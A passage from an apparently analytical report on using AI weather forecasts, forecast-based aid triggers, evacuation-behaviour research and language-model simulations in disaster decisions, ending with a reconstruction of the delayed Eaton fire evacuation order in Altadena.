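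Another explanation is that these models each produced a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to minimise either the squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible futures, or the absolute error, which rewards predicting the median. If there is a 20 percent chance of 45 degrees and an 80 percent chance of 35, the average is 37 and the median is 35, so a model that forecasts either will miss the 45-degree record whenever it occurs. An ensemble produces many forecasts and can put a fifth of them at 45. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European physics ensemble on records set over land in 2022. The AI ensembles were better for heat and cold at almost every forecast range. As records were broken by wider margins, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction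 models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports a similar result for heat, with the AI models missing far fewer records than the physics ensemble.

The choice of which days to score also affects which forecasting model looks better. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, ran three single-forecast AI models and a physics model on the same record-breaking events. The AI models mostly erred by missing extremes and the physics model by raising false alarms. Scoring only the days when a record fell leaves out the false alarms, so the physics model comes out ahead. Scoring every day usually reverses the ranking.

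This evidence weakens the GAO's objection for heat and cold, but much less so for floods and fires. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a grid with cells more than 150 kilometres across, far too coarse to resolve a single valley.

### When a forecast is worth acting on

Whether a miss is worse than a false alarm depends on what each one costs. Suppose an action costs C and would avert a loss of L if the flood came, and the probability of the flood is p. An agency that acts pays C whether or not the flood comes. An agency that waits loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL, that is, when

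p > C/L

Under the cost-loss rule, an agency acts when the probability of a flood reaches the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If moving a hospital's equipment and stocks to higher ground costs 2 million dollars and would save 20 million in a flood, the threshold is 2/20, or 10 percent. An agency that acts at 10 percent will act in vain nine times out of ten. Ten such actions cost 20 million and the one that succeeds saves 20 million, so the agency breaks even at the threshold and gains when the probability is higher.

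Many people find this hard to accept because a manager who acts in vain nine times looks incompetent. In an invented example with the same costs as before, a flood follows ten of a hundred threatening forecasts.

| Policy | Times it acts | Floods it is ready for | False alarms and misses | Total cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Always act | 100 | 10 | 90 | 200 |
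| Follow a cautious model | 10 | 6 | 8 | 100 |
| Follow an alarm-prone model | 30 | 9 | 22 | 80 |

The alarm-prone model is still the better one to follow, even though it makes almost three times as many mistakes, because a miss costs 18 million more than acting would have, as much as nine false alarms. So when precautions are cheap and the possible losses are large, missing extremes is the more expensive fault. Biegert and colleagues found this tendency in single-forecast AI models, but it can often be corrected. They traced most of the difference between the models to miscalibration, meaning that the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. The models were about equally good at telling risky days from safe ones. If floods follow 10 percent of the occasions on which a model gives them a 6 percent chance, the agency should act when the forecast is 6 percent.

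The rule has other gaps. Someone has to put a value on lives before L can be calculated. Repeated false alarms may make residents less willing to leave next time, and C should include that harm, but agencies rarely know how large it is. The rule also treats the choice as now or never, although an agency can often wait six hours for a better forecast if that still leaves enough time to act.

### Triggers, and money that arrives before the flood

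An official who must decide under pressure whether a forecast justifies action will be tempted to wait for certainty. A trigger, which is a forecast threshold agreed in advance, lets people make that decision in calmer conditions. The people responsible choose the action, estimate its costs, run the forecasting system over past years to see how often each threshold would have led them to act, and agree on a threshold. On the day, nobody has to argue about whether the forecast is bad enough. The gates of Rotterdam's storm-surge barrier close on such a trigger.

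Humanitarian agencies use triggers to pay for help before a flood. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which had mostly paid out after disasters, tried this in Bangladesh in 2020. Before the monsoon, UN agencies agreed who would receive what, and tied the plan to two triggers based on the Jamuna river at the Bahadurabad gauge. Preparations, such as checking the lists of recipients, would start if GloFAS forecast a better than even chance that the river would stay for three days above a flow it reaches about once in five years. Distribution would begin only if Bangladesh's flood centre then forecast, five days ahead, a level at least 0.85 metres above the official danger mark. Both were conventional forecasts, but an AI forecast could replace them without any other change to the scheme.

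The forecasts crossed the first threshold in early July and the second about a week later. The fund released 5.2 million dollars. Among other help, the World Food Programme sent about 53 dollars each by mobile phone to some 23,000 households. The fund's head, the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, had endorsed the plan in advance but could still have withheld the money. The second threshold was a more useful safeguard than that power. If the river forecast had eased before reaching it, the agencies would have spent money only on getting ready, whereas nobody could recall the payments once they went out.

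Ashley Pople and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), compared households that received the cash with similar ones that the programme had not paid. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating somewhat better, had lost fewer possessions and had borrowed less on bad terms. The study was not a randomised trial, and its main comparison is between early money and no money. The argument for paying on a forecast is that 53 dollars before a flood does more good than 53 dollars a few weeks after it, and this comparison can't settle whether that is true.

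By the cost-loss rule, a threshold of 50 percent suits an action that prevents losses of only twice its cost. Emergency cash may well prevent more, so the designers were probably too cautious if they cared only about the expected benefit. But the fund had a fixed budget and donors to persuade, and acting in vain in its first year might have ended the experiment. A trigger tied to one gauge can also leave people beside another river without money when their houses flood but the gauge stays low. A model that covers ungauged rivers could reduce this problem if it is accurate there. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash, has used Google's forecasts for a similar scheme in Nigeria.

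A language model could in principle weigh more evidence than a single gauge provides. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents gather reports, test competing explanations and attach probabilities, with human analysts in the loop. It reports that the analysts were less overloaded but gives no measurements. Building a trigger on such a system would be difficult because the model may have read about past floods during training, in which case testing it on those floods would overstate its accuracy.

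### Applying the five questions

The release of aid is a good candidate for delegation, even though five days would be enough for a person to approve the payment. A false alarm does little harm, because a poor family that receives 53 dollars without a flood can still use the money, and for the same reason it hardly matters that the payment can't be reversed. An official can check the trigger by comparing one forecast with one threshold, and can test it against river records from many past monsoons. Up to a fixed budget, a person's approval on the day would add little except delay. The scheme needs a fallback in case the forecast feed fails, perhaps a named official who reads the gauge and decides.

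Smoke detection differs because minutes count, but the machine can safely act first there too, with a human on the loop. Fire-spread predictions fail the last of the five questions because agencies have too little evidence from extreme fires, so these predictions should remain decision support for now.

People should also keep control of the official hurricane forecast, though the case for this is less clear-cut than it was two years ago. Forecasters have hours between updates, an error can lose a city a day of evacuation time, and DeepMind's model has only two seasons behind it, with few landfalls by the strongest storms. Forecasters can also check the model quickly against others that work on different principles. If DeepMind's model keeps its lead, the Center will need to know which of its forecasters' changes to the model's track make the forecast more accurate. It could find out with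 little extra work by saving each unaltered track and scoring both versions after the season.

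## Predicting how people will respond to a warning

Some people stay after an evacuation order, and others leave without one. To estimate evacuation traffic, officials therefore have to predict choices both inside and outside the danger area. Researchers can predict roughly how many people will leave in a large hurricane. They know less about how quickly people leave in a wildfire, and they have hardly any direct measurements of how one household's choice affects another's.

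### From hearing a warning to leaving

Much of the research on evacuation builds on the Protective Action Decision Model, which the disaster researchers Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry set out in its current form in 2012. It starts with what a person notices, such as smoke over a ridge, a neighbour loading a car or a text message from the sheriff. These cues shape the person's beliefs about the danger, the possible responses and whoever is giving the advice. The person then has to decide whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best and whether they have to do it now. Someone who can't settle one of these questions looks for more information, usually by calling relatives, checking the news or asking next door.

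*Protection or Peril of Following the Crowd in a Pandemic-Concurrent Flood Evacuation* (Borowski and Stathopoulos, 2022) describes a related line of research that divides the response to a warning into six stages, which are hearing, confirming, understanding, believing, personalising and responding. An evacuation order can fail at any stage. A resident who sleeps through it needs a knock on the door, one who believes the fire is real but expects it to stop at the highway needs a clearer message, and one who is convinced but has no car needs a bus. All three count as people who stayed, so a forecast that 40 percent of a neighbourhood will stay isn't enough for an agency to choose a response.

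Confirming a warning takes time, but it is a sensible reaction to a surprising message. Officials who withhold bad news for fear of panic are probably worrying about the wrong thing, since Borowski and Stathopoulos cite several studies in which researchers rarely observed panic.

The Protective Action Decision Model lists what influences a household's response to a warning but doesn't measure those influences. Researchers collect quantitative data by surveying residents after a disaster or, more recently, by tracking the locations of their phones.

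### Leaving without an order

In September 2005, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Hurricane Rita reached Category 5 in the Gulf of Mexico while heading towards Galveston and Houston. Officials ordered people to leave the coastal and low-lying areas. Common estimates are that about 2.5 million people left the region, and some exceed 3 million. Well over a million of them had not been ordered to leave. Traffic jams stretched for up to a hundred miles, and cars ran out of fuel in extreme heat. Rita then turned and came ashore near the Louisiana border, sparing Houston.

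The storm's wind and water killed about seven people. Roughly a hundred died in the evacuation, though counts vary. Some collapsed from heat in stationary cars, and 23 were nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire near Dallas.

When people leave without being told to, researchers call it a shadow evacuation. Leaving can be reasonable for each household. A family just north of the evacuation zone knew that people had recently drowned in New Orleans and could not have known that Rita would turn. But those families used the same roads as people on the coast, who were in more danger from the storm surge.

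The best measurement of shadow evacuation comes from Hurricane Irma, which struck Florida in September 2017. In *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data*, Darzi, Frias-Martinez and colleagues (2021) tracked the phones of 807,623 Florida residents. They inferred each person's home from the phone's night-time positions in August, and counted the person as having left if the phone was not detected within a mile of home during the storm.

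| Order where the person lived | Phones | Share that left | Share of everyone who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 125,399 | 57.92% | 24% |
| Voluntary | 114,392 | 33.68% | 13% |
| None | 567,832 | 32.98% | 63% |

Suppose officials order 100,000 people to leave and 300,000 others live nearby. If both groups behave as Floridians did, about 58,000 of the first group and 99,000 of the second will leave, putting 157,000 people on the road. A planner who expected everyone under the order to leave, and nobody else, would have prepared for 100,000.

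These percentages are only a rough guide. Darzi and colleagues describe no correction for people who would have been away from home anyway. If that was one person in ten, the groups shrink to about 48,000 people with an order and 69,000 without one, so the second is still larger. Irma was an extreme case, a Category 5 storm that threatened most of the state for days, and a smaller hurricane would probably lead fewer people outside the zones to leave. But a telephone poll a month after the storm gave almost the same results, with 57 percent of people under mandatory orders saying they left and 33 percent of Floridians leaving overall. Phone data and people's memories are prone to different errors, so the agreement is reassuring.

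The table can't show how much difference an order makes. The evacuation rate was 25 percentage points higher in the mandatory zones than among people with no order, but many people in those zones lived beside the sea and would have left anyway. Among people with no order, 36.6 percent of those in low-lying homes left, compared with 28.4 percent of those living at elevations above 50 metres. Voluntary orders seem to have added almost nothing to the evacuation rate.

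Orders also had less effect when they came late. Irma reached Florida on 10 September, and departures peaked the day before. Most evacuees whose orders came on 9 or 10 September had already left. Where orders came between 6 and 8 September, departures rose the next day. Darzi and colleagues conclude that officials should give the order at least two days before landfall.

Darzi and colleagues used data from 800,000 phones to build a statistical model of who left, based on the type of order, the height of the home above sea level, neighbourhood figures for age, income and race, and each person's travel habits in August. Nearly every factor was statistically significant, as one would expect with a sample that large, but the model's fit was 0.031 on a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall rate. An agency could use the model to estimate how many people in a county will leave,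 but it would be nearly useless for identifying which houses on a street will still have people in them.

### When one departure causes another

In the Irma percentages, each household's choice is a separate event. But if families leave partly because their neighbours did, the total can change abruptly. This is a behavioural cascade, in which each person's choice changes the next person's. In the standard model, published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does.

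Suppose each household on a street of 100 leaves once a certain number of others have left, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The household with threshold 0 leaves as soon as it hears the warning. The household with threshold 1 then follows, then the household with threshold 2, and this continues until the street is empty.

If one household's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first household still leaves. Every remaining household now needs to see at least two departures and has seen only one, so nobody else moves. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference too small for any survey to detect, but the number of households that leave falls from 100 to 1.

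The same rule holds for any street. If N households have left at one moment, then at the next moment

households gone = number of households whose threshold is N or less

and the cascade stops when this number no longer grows. In *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017), a mathematical paper on how diseases and behaviour spread, the outcome of Granovetter's model depends only on how the thresholds are distributed. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) works through populations of ten. Evenly spaced thresholds carry everyone along in nine steps, while a population split between low and high thresholds stops at five, because nobody's threshold falls in the gap.

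Even a survey that measured a city's evacuation thresholds perfectly would not let planners predict what any one street will do. A household's threshold is the number of other households on its street that must leave before it does. Suppose thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common across the city, and each street contains a random hundred households. On 37 percent of streets no household has a threshold of 0, so nobody leaves (0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37). On about 3 percent of streets everyone leaves, and on the rest some households leave and others stay.

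Households pay more attention to some people than to others. In 2011 Samiul Hasan and Satish Ukkusuri adapted the threshold model to evacuation by placing households in a network of relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. In models of this kind, the threshold is usually the share of a household's contacts that must leave before it does. If that share is a quarter, a household with four contacts leaves after one departure, and a household with ten leaves after three. Households with many contacts are therefore harder to prompt to leave, but where households have very few contacts, a departure influences almost nobody. A single household can set off a citywide cascade of departures only when the number of contacts lies between these extremes, a range network researchers call the cascade window.

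Where the first departures happen also matters. *Effects of Property Recovery Incentives and Social Interaction on Self-Evacuation Decisions* (2026) simulates a population in which some residents have priority for an incentive. The evacuation rate could jump suddenly when a few of the other residents, scattered at random, had already decided to go, but it rose only gradually when all the others began by staying.

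In the summer of 2020, Borowski and Stathopoulos asked 586 people in six US states to imagine a flood and choose between staying at home and three kinds of shared or private ride. Respondents were told what percentage of their close contacts had chosen each option. People were more likely to leave when their contacts were leaving, but the effect varied widely between respondents and weakened as the flood threat grew. That fits the Protective Action Decision Model, since people who can see the danger have less need to go by what their neighbours do. The findings come from questionnaire answers given during a pandemic, when following a crowd carried its own risk.

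Nobody has measured the thresholds of a real street before a disaster. Afterwards it is hard to say whether there was a cascade, because neighbours who leave within minutes of each other may have copied one another or may have smelled the same smoke. Threshold models also usually leave out the opposite influence, in which a family sees lit windows next door and decides it is safe to stay. An agency therefore can't use a cascade model to predict how many households will leave, but it can use one to look for places where effort might have more effect than it seems. In the stalled street, for example, a deputy who persuades any one more household to go restarts the whole chain of departures.

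### What phones recorded in four wildfires

People have days to talk to each other before a hurricane, but some had only hours in the Palisades and Eaton fires, which began in Los Angeles County on 7 January 2025. In *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026) used counts of Facebook users who had location services turned on, in squares 2.4 kilometres wide at eight-hour intervals. They compared each count with the average for the same square over 45 days before the fires, and treated a drop as the share of people who had left.

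During the day on 8 January, the drop ranged from zero in some squares to 95 percent in others. It was largest beside the fires and smaller further away. The average drop across the evacuation zones peaked at about 60 percent in the Palisades fire and 40 percent in the Eaton fire.

The clearest contrast was in Altadena, on the edge of the Eaton fire. Residents east of Lake Avenue received an evacuation order at about 8 p.m., and those west of it at 3:25 the next morning. The next section covers why the orders came at different times. In the west, the number of people who had left began to climb after the order and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. The fire killed 17 people, all west of Lake Avenue, 15 of them in the area that received its first order at 3:25 a.m.

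Jiang and colleagues conclude that late and night-time orders lowered compliance, which is very plausible, but their data can't separate the two causes. The western order arrived in an interval that runs from midnight to eight, which includes the dawn as well as the night. To protect privacy, Facebook's owner, Meta, also adds random noise to the counts and blends each square with its neighbours, which blurs a boundary like Lake Avenue.

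The study's figures for delay deserve less trust. Its formula counts a person again in every interval they are away, multiplied by the hours since the order. Someone who leaves promptly and stays away for three days therefore adds more to the "delay" than someone who leaves on the second day, and a person who never leaves adds nothing. The study also gives two different times for the first Palisades order: ten hours after the fire began in its text, and ninety minutes after in its timeline.

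Jiang and colleagues also flagged eleven squares where the damage was severe and few people had left. On average, these squares had more non-White residents and fewer people with degrees. Five of them lie in West Altadena, where officials issued evacuation orders late, so the low departure rates there don't show that residents ignored orders. A model trained on such data could wrongly learn that people in certain neighbourhoods don't respond to warnings.

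A pattern seen in one neighbourhood may not hold in the next either, even in the same fire. In *Social Vulnerabilities and Wildfire Evacuations*, Sun, Forrister and colleagues (2024) studied phone data from the 2019 Kincade fire in California and found that the link between social disadvantage and evacuating varied significantly from one small area to another.

People's past habits and friendships can help predict where they will go. In *Social homophily predicts evacuation destination choice and long-term displacement decisions*, Raipat and Yabe (2025) used phone data from Colorado's Marshall fire, which began on 30 December 2021, to compare where evacuees spent the night with simulated destinations drawn at random, with large and nearby places more likely to be chosen. The real destinations were more similar to the evacuees' home areas in income, education and race, and had more Facebook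 friendships with those areas. Adding people's travel habits before the fire to a model of how far they went raised the share of variation explained from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, leaving about nine tenths unexplained.

Raipat and Yabe tested whether social ties predicted where people went, but not whether a friend's departure made anyone leave, so their work is not evidence for or against cascades. Their count of evacuees may also include people on holiday, because it covers anyone living within 100 kilometres of the fire who slept mostly in another neighbourhood over the following three days, around New Year. Habitual travellers were more likely to be counted as evacuees, as one would expect if some were visiting relatives.

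### Language models as simulated residents

Because real residents are hard to observe, an agency might use a language model to simulate them. A researcher gives the model a description of a person and a situation, asks what the person would do, and repeats this for a whole simulated town. The agency can then study how the town might respond to a disaster that has never happened. But the results can mislead, because a simulated resident can give a convincing reason for a choice that real people seldom make.

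The closest test against real evacuations is *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used surveys of people who had lived through the Carr, Kincade and Marshall fires. A language model read each person's answers, estimated how threatened the person had felt, and predicted whether they left. It could also look up its earlier mistakes about similar people. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, first for the three fires mixed together and then for a fire the system had not trained on.

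| Method | Fires mixed | Trained on Marshall, tested on Kincade | Trained on Kincade, tested on Marshall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' system, using Claude 3.5 | 89.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 73.8 | 73.3 | 57.1 |
| Statistical model based on perceptions of risk | 73.2 | 67.8 | 59.3 |
| Random forest, a standard machine-learning method | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.0 |

Chen and colleagues' system beats the older methods in most of the table. The random forest reached 80 percent accuracy by predicting that everyone would leave, as four in five people in the Kincade survey did. Chen and colleagues' system identified 87 percent of the people who stayed, but it also wrongly classed many who left as staying. Its error rates imply that it expected about 37 percent to stay, when fewer than 20 percent did. An agency that planned door-to-door checks on that estimate would have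 sent about twice as many crews as it needed, which is a large error, though better than sending too few.

The system also had survey answers collected after the fire, in which people described their warnings, preparations and experiences. No agency has this information before a fire. Chen and colleagues cite research in which language models overestimated how rationally people behave.

A model does worse when it has only basic facts about a person. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, surveyed 946 Florida residents after Hurricane Milton in 2024. They gave a language model the age, income, housing and similar details of 189 of them and asked it to predict their answers about daily routines and hurricane preparations. The predictions were off by about one level on a five-point scale. In a related test, the model filled in missing answers.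 It guessed too low for people with several disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability, and too high for everyone else, so its average error was almost zero. Planners checking only the average would have missed these errors, and disadvantaged residents are the ones they most need to predict correctly. The survey covered preparation, so it can't show whether the model would predict who evacuates.

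*Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (Xia, Kuang and Hu, 2026) compared a simulated population with an independent survey of Philadelphia households during a heatwave in July 2024. With no data about real routines, the simulated residents spent much of the day on bodily needs such as eating and sleeping and did almost no work. Adding daily routines from national time-use surveys brought the results much closer to the real population's day. But the improved simulation reproduced only 46 percent of the size of the change in people's routines during the heatwave, compared with 21 percent for the original. Evacuation planners need to predict this kind of change, which is harder to simulate than an ordinary day. It is unknown whether an evacuation simulation would fall short by a similar amount.

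Other simulations have hardly been tested against real people's behaviour. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues, 2026) uses the Protective Action Decision Model to simulate residents who decide step by step whether to leave, which way to go and when to turn back. The researchers placed one cautious and one daring resident near a stationary fire and confirmed that the cautious one kept further away. They note that there is no record of real people's decisions at each step to compare with the rest of the simulated behaviour. *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians fleeing an armed attacker in a plaza. After seeing the attacker, the simulated pedestrians judged the situation dangerous 99.6 percent of the time, but their instructions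 had told them that seeing the attacker was strong evidence of danger.

Stronger models have come out since most of these studies, and they may well predict people's behavior better. To find out, an agency would need hour-by-hour records of what real households did in a disaster that was not in the model's training data.

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

Officials often worry that people who evacuate for a storm that misses will ignore the next order. The evidence for this differs by hazard. In 1996 two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, threatened South Carolina within two months and then came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents afterwards and found little sign that the false alarms had discouraged them from evacuating. For tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in parts of the United States where a larger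 share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths.

Both findings may be right. Some counties get several tornado warnings a year, each leaving only minutes to react, and most residents never learn how close the tornado came. Hurricane evacuation orders are rare, and days of television coverage explain why the storm turned. The studies also used different evidence, since Dow and Cutter relied on what people told them, while Simmons and Sutter inferred behaviour from casualty counts. A bad journey may discourage people from evacuating again more than a false alarm does. A family that spent twenty hours in a car during Rita has a reason to stay next time even if it still trusts the forecast.

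A rough calculation shows how large the false-alarm effect would have to be to justify withholding an evacuation order. Suppose a storm has a 20 percent chance of striking a zone of 100,000 people, and an order would make 25,000 more of them leave, the most the Irma gap suggests. Withholding the order then leaves an average of 5,000 more people in the storm's path. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a false alarm makes 3,000 more people stay next time. This alarm has an 80 percent chance of being false and the next storm has a 20 percent chance of striking, so issuing the order leaves an average of 480 more people in the next storm's path. The loss of trust would have to last for about ten more orders to outweigh the benefit of this one, or five if the order moves only 12,000 people. For hurricanes, then, the risk of losing trust through a false alarm is a weak reason to wait, though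 this comparison leaves out the deaths and costs that a needless evacuation causes.

### Which predictions an agency can use

An agency planning for a hurricane can rely on the broad pattern from Irma, in which somewhat more than half of the people under a mandatory order left, along with a large number who had no order (the shadow evacuation). Its traffic plans should use a range for the shadow evacuation, perhaps 15 to 35 percent of the people with no order, and the agency should check that the plans still work at the top of the range. The number of evacuees is one of the main inputs to the clearance time, so a plan that counts only people in the evacuation zones will underestimate it.

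For a wildfire, the dependable predictions are about the direction of an effect rather than its size. People near the flames leave more readily than people further off, and an order in the middle of the night will reach many people slowly. Officials can also expect most evacuees to go to private homes. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in both Los Angeles fires, about three quarters of evacuation trips went to residential areas and about 3 percent to hotels. They inferred this from land use in each destination square, which overstates the share going to homes, but earlier surveys also found that friends and relatives take in many evacuees.

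No agency should rely on a prediction of what a particular household will do, or of exactly when people on a street will start leaving in large numbers. Simulated residents are useful for tasks where a planner can easily spot and correct mistakes, such as drafting survey questions or finding gaps in an exercise. For example, a simulated resident without a car may lead the planner to notice that the evacuation plan includes no buses. Planners should not put totals from such a simulation into the plan until someone has compared them with a real evacuation.

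During an event, counting the people who remain is usually better than predicting what they will do. In a hurricane, phone counts every eight hours can show which neighbourhoods still have people in them while there is time to send help. In a fast wildfire those counts come too late, and traffic sensors or deputies on the street have to provide the information. Software could safely use such counts to suggest where deputies should knock next, because an unnecessary visit takes only a few minutes. Using a prediction to withhold a warning is much more dangerous, for instance if software predicted that the people of one neighbourhood would ignore it or that their cars would block the road. The residents would never know that they had missed a warning, and if the prediction was wrong they would have lost the time they needed to leave.

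## Deciding to order an evacuation

The number of people who will leave determines how early an official has to order them out. Three quantities fix the latest moment at which the order still works:

latest time for the order = expected arrival of the hazard − clearance time − time people need to get the message and pack

In the previous section's example, 58,000 people leave under an order and 99,000 leave without one. Suppose each vehicle carries 2.5 people and the roads out carry 2,400 vehicles an hour, roughly as many as two crowded motorway lanes.

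| | People under the order only | With the shadow evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| People leaving | 58,000 | 157,000 |
| Vehicles | 23,200 | 62,800 |
| Clearance time | about 10 hours | about 26 hours |

If dangerous winds will arrive at 6 p.m. on Saturday and people need four hours to hear the order and pack, a planner who ignores the shadow evacuation (people who leave without being ordered to) would give the order at 4 a.m. on Saturday instead of noon on Friday. As a result, about 97,000 people would still be waiting to get out when the wind arrived. Most of them would come from places the storm surge can't reach, but they would be in the same queue as the people from the coast.

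Adding the packing time to the clearance time is slightly too cautious, because the first families drive off while others are still packing. But the calculation doesn't allow for stopped traffic, and one bad crash can add hours.

An earlier evacuation order has to rely on a less certain forecast. Interpolating between the 2025 Atlantic track errors shows that DeepMind's model was about as accurate 48 hours ahead as the official forecast was 38 hours ahead. A mayor who would accept that much uncertainty could therefore have decided about ten hours sooner by using the model. That is probably the most time AI can save in a hurricane evacuation, and the mayor still makes the decision.

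### Zones and phasing

Agencies divide their territory into evacuation zones before any emergency, so that officials can name places people already know when they order an evacuation. Coastal counties usually draw zones by how far a storm surge would reach. Counties with wildfires tend to draw them along roads and neighbourhoods.

Zones let officials phase an order, sending the coast out first and the next zone some hours later. Phasing doesn't increase road capacity, so the 157,000 people still need 26 hours, but it changes who waits. If the 58,000 people from the coast go first, the last of them is out after ten hours, whereas if everyone leaves together, some coastal families are still in the queue at the end. Hospitals and nursing homes often need to start earlier than anyone else because loading frail patients is slow. But phasing works only if people wait their turn, and the other 99,000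 are leaving without having been told to.

A badly drawn zone can also split people who face the same danger. Inyo County, in eastern California, had to correct its zones after an algorithm from the software company Genasys put a boundary down the middle of a main street. The county's emergency manager said in Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* that officials would never evacuate only one side of that street. Lake Avenue was likewise the boundary between zones in Altadena.

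### The late order in West Altadena

Two consulting firms have reconstructed the night of the Eaton fire for Los Angeles County. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) covers both of the county's major fires in January 2025. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) covers only the delayed evacuation alerts west of Lake Avenue.

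The fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025, and by 6:45 the wind had grounded the aircraft that would normally have tracked it. The fire first ran east, as a 1993 fire on the same slopes had. By 9 p.m. officials had ordered evacuations up to the eastern side of Lake Avenue, which commanders regarded as a wide safety margin. Meanwhile the fire was also creeping west through the mountains, out of their sight.

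Fire department staff in the field remember suggesting shortly before midnight that the evacuation orders extend west along the Altadena foothills to La Cañada. Staff at the unified command post don't remember hearing this. At 12:55 a.m. a building west of the avenue was on fire, the earliest case there that investigators could confirm, according to Los Angeles County's extract from the McChrystal review. Between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., commanders asked for no new warnings or orders.

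After a radio report at 2:18 that the fire was moving west along the foothills, a chief officer at the command post started choosing zones to evacuate. He worked with a representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management, who passed the list to colleagues at the emergency operations centre at about 3:00. They sent the order for thirteen zones at 3:25.

This relay was the county's normal procedure. Commanders chose the areas, and one emergency management employee phoned or texted another, who entered the zones in the alert software. Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that this took 20 to 30 minutes, down from 30 to 60 under the previous system. The county had signed the contract for the new software only in November, and four employees had been trained on it. An experienced staff member was away at a training event, which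 left less knowledgeable people in key positions.

Los Angeles County's Office of Emergency Management had 37 full-time employees. New York City's equivalent has more than 200, a McChrystal Group partner pointed out in LAist's *After-Action Report Finds 'Outdated, Unclear and Contradictory' Alerts Hampered Eaton Fire Evacuations* (2025). The sheriff's department, whose deputies go door to door telling people to evacuate, had more than 900 vacancies. County policies also contradicted one another on who could decide to issue an evacuation warning or order.

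McChrystal Group concluded that there was "no single point of failure" but a series of weaknesses. The county had asked for a review that would help it learn, not assign blame. The finding is fair, but it doesn't explain how much each weakness mattered. Faster software and a bigger office might have cut some of the 67 minutes between the radio report and the order, but they would not have helped in the hours before 2:18, when nobody with authority thought West Altadena needed an order.

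### The 2026 investigation and its critics

To examine those earlier hours, Citygate interviewed 14 fire, sheriff's and emergency management staff and checked their accounts against phone records, dispatch logs and satellite maps. In May 2026 it reported "no failure" by commanders to request the order sooner. It argued that commanders could not see the fire, acted as soon as they heard it was moving west, and got the order out before the main front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5:13.

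Citygate also disputed the suggestion made before midnight. It found that after a six-minute call with the incident commander at 11:24 p.m., the operations chief had sent texts naming two zones in Sierra Madre, east of the fire's origin, and adding "All along the foothill". McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the original review, accepts that the texts do not confirm the request for Altadena. They don't rule it out either, because there is no record of what the two men said on the call.

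The two Sierra Madre zones had been under an evacuation order since 11:08, but the texts show that the operations chief was still asking for the order at 11:30. A minute later the commander replied that the zones were in the queue. Apparently neither knew what the public had already been told. A shared map showing the current status of every zone would have fixed this without AI.

Residents rejected the report, and the group Altadena for Accountability objected that it relied on the recollections of fire department insiders and sidelined people who were there, according to HeySoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026). Joy Chen, who leads a network of fire survivors, said her alert came at 5:45 a.m. County records support her account. The Los Angeles Times article *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026) reported that at least two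 zones west of Lake Avenue got no order until 5:43, and Citygate didn't explain the gap. Citygate's finding that planners had chosen Lake Avenue simply because it was a long, convenient street did not satisfy people who knew it as the old line of racial segregation in housing. The state attorney general opened a civil rights investigation in February 2026.

The two sides disagree partly because they time the order against different events. The order came 1 hour and 48 minutes before the main fire front arrived, but two and a half hours after houses began burning, whatever lit them. For a household, the second measure is better, because a roof set alight by a fallen power line is as dangerous as one set alight by the front.

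California's state auditor instead measured how far the fire was from a zone when the alert went out. All 19 people killed by the Eaton fire (Jiang and colleagues used a count of 17) died in nine groups of zones that got phone alerts only once the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, according to *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). The auditors did not establish that late alerts caused any of the deaths.

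Citygate asked what commanders could reasonably have known, and its answer may well be right. The more useful question is what should happen when commanders know they can't see the fire. In January 2025 the default was to do nothing until someone reported fire. The fire department has since adopted a policy of warning the zones that border any zone under an evacuation order. If that policy had applied that night, residents just across Lake Avenue would have received a warning at around 9 p.m., more than six hours before their order.

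### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Commanders in Altadena lacked information, whereas in the Spanish region of Valencia much of the information existed but the decision was delayed in a meeting.

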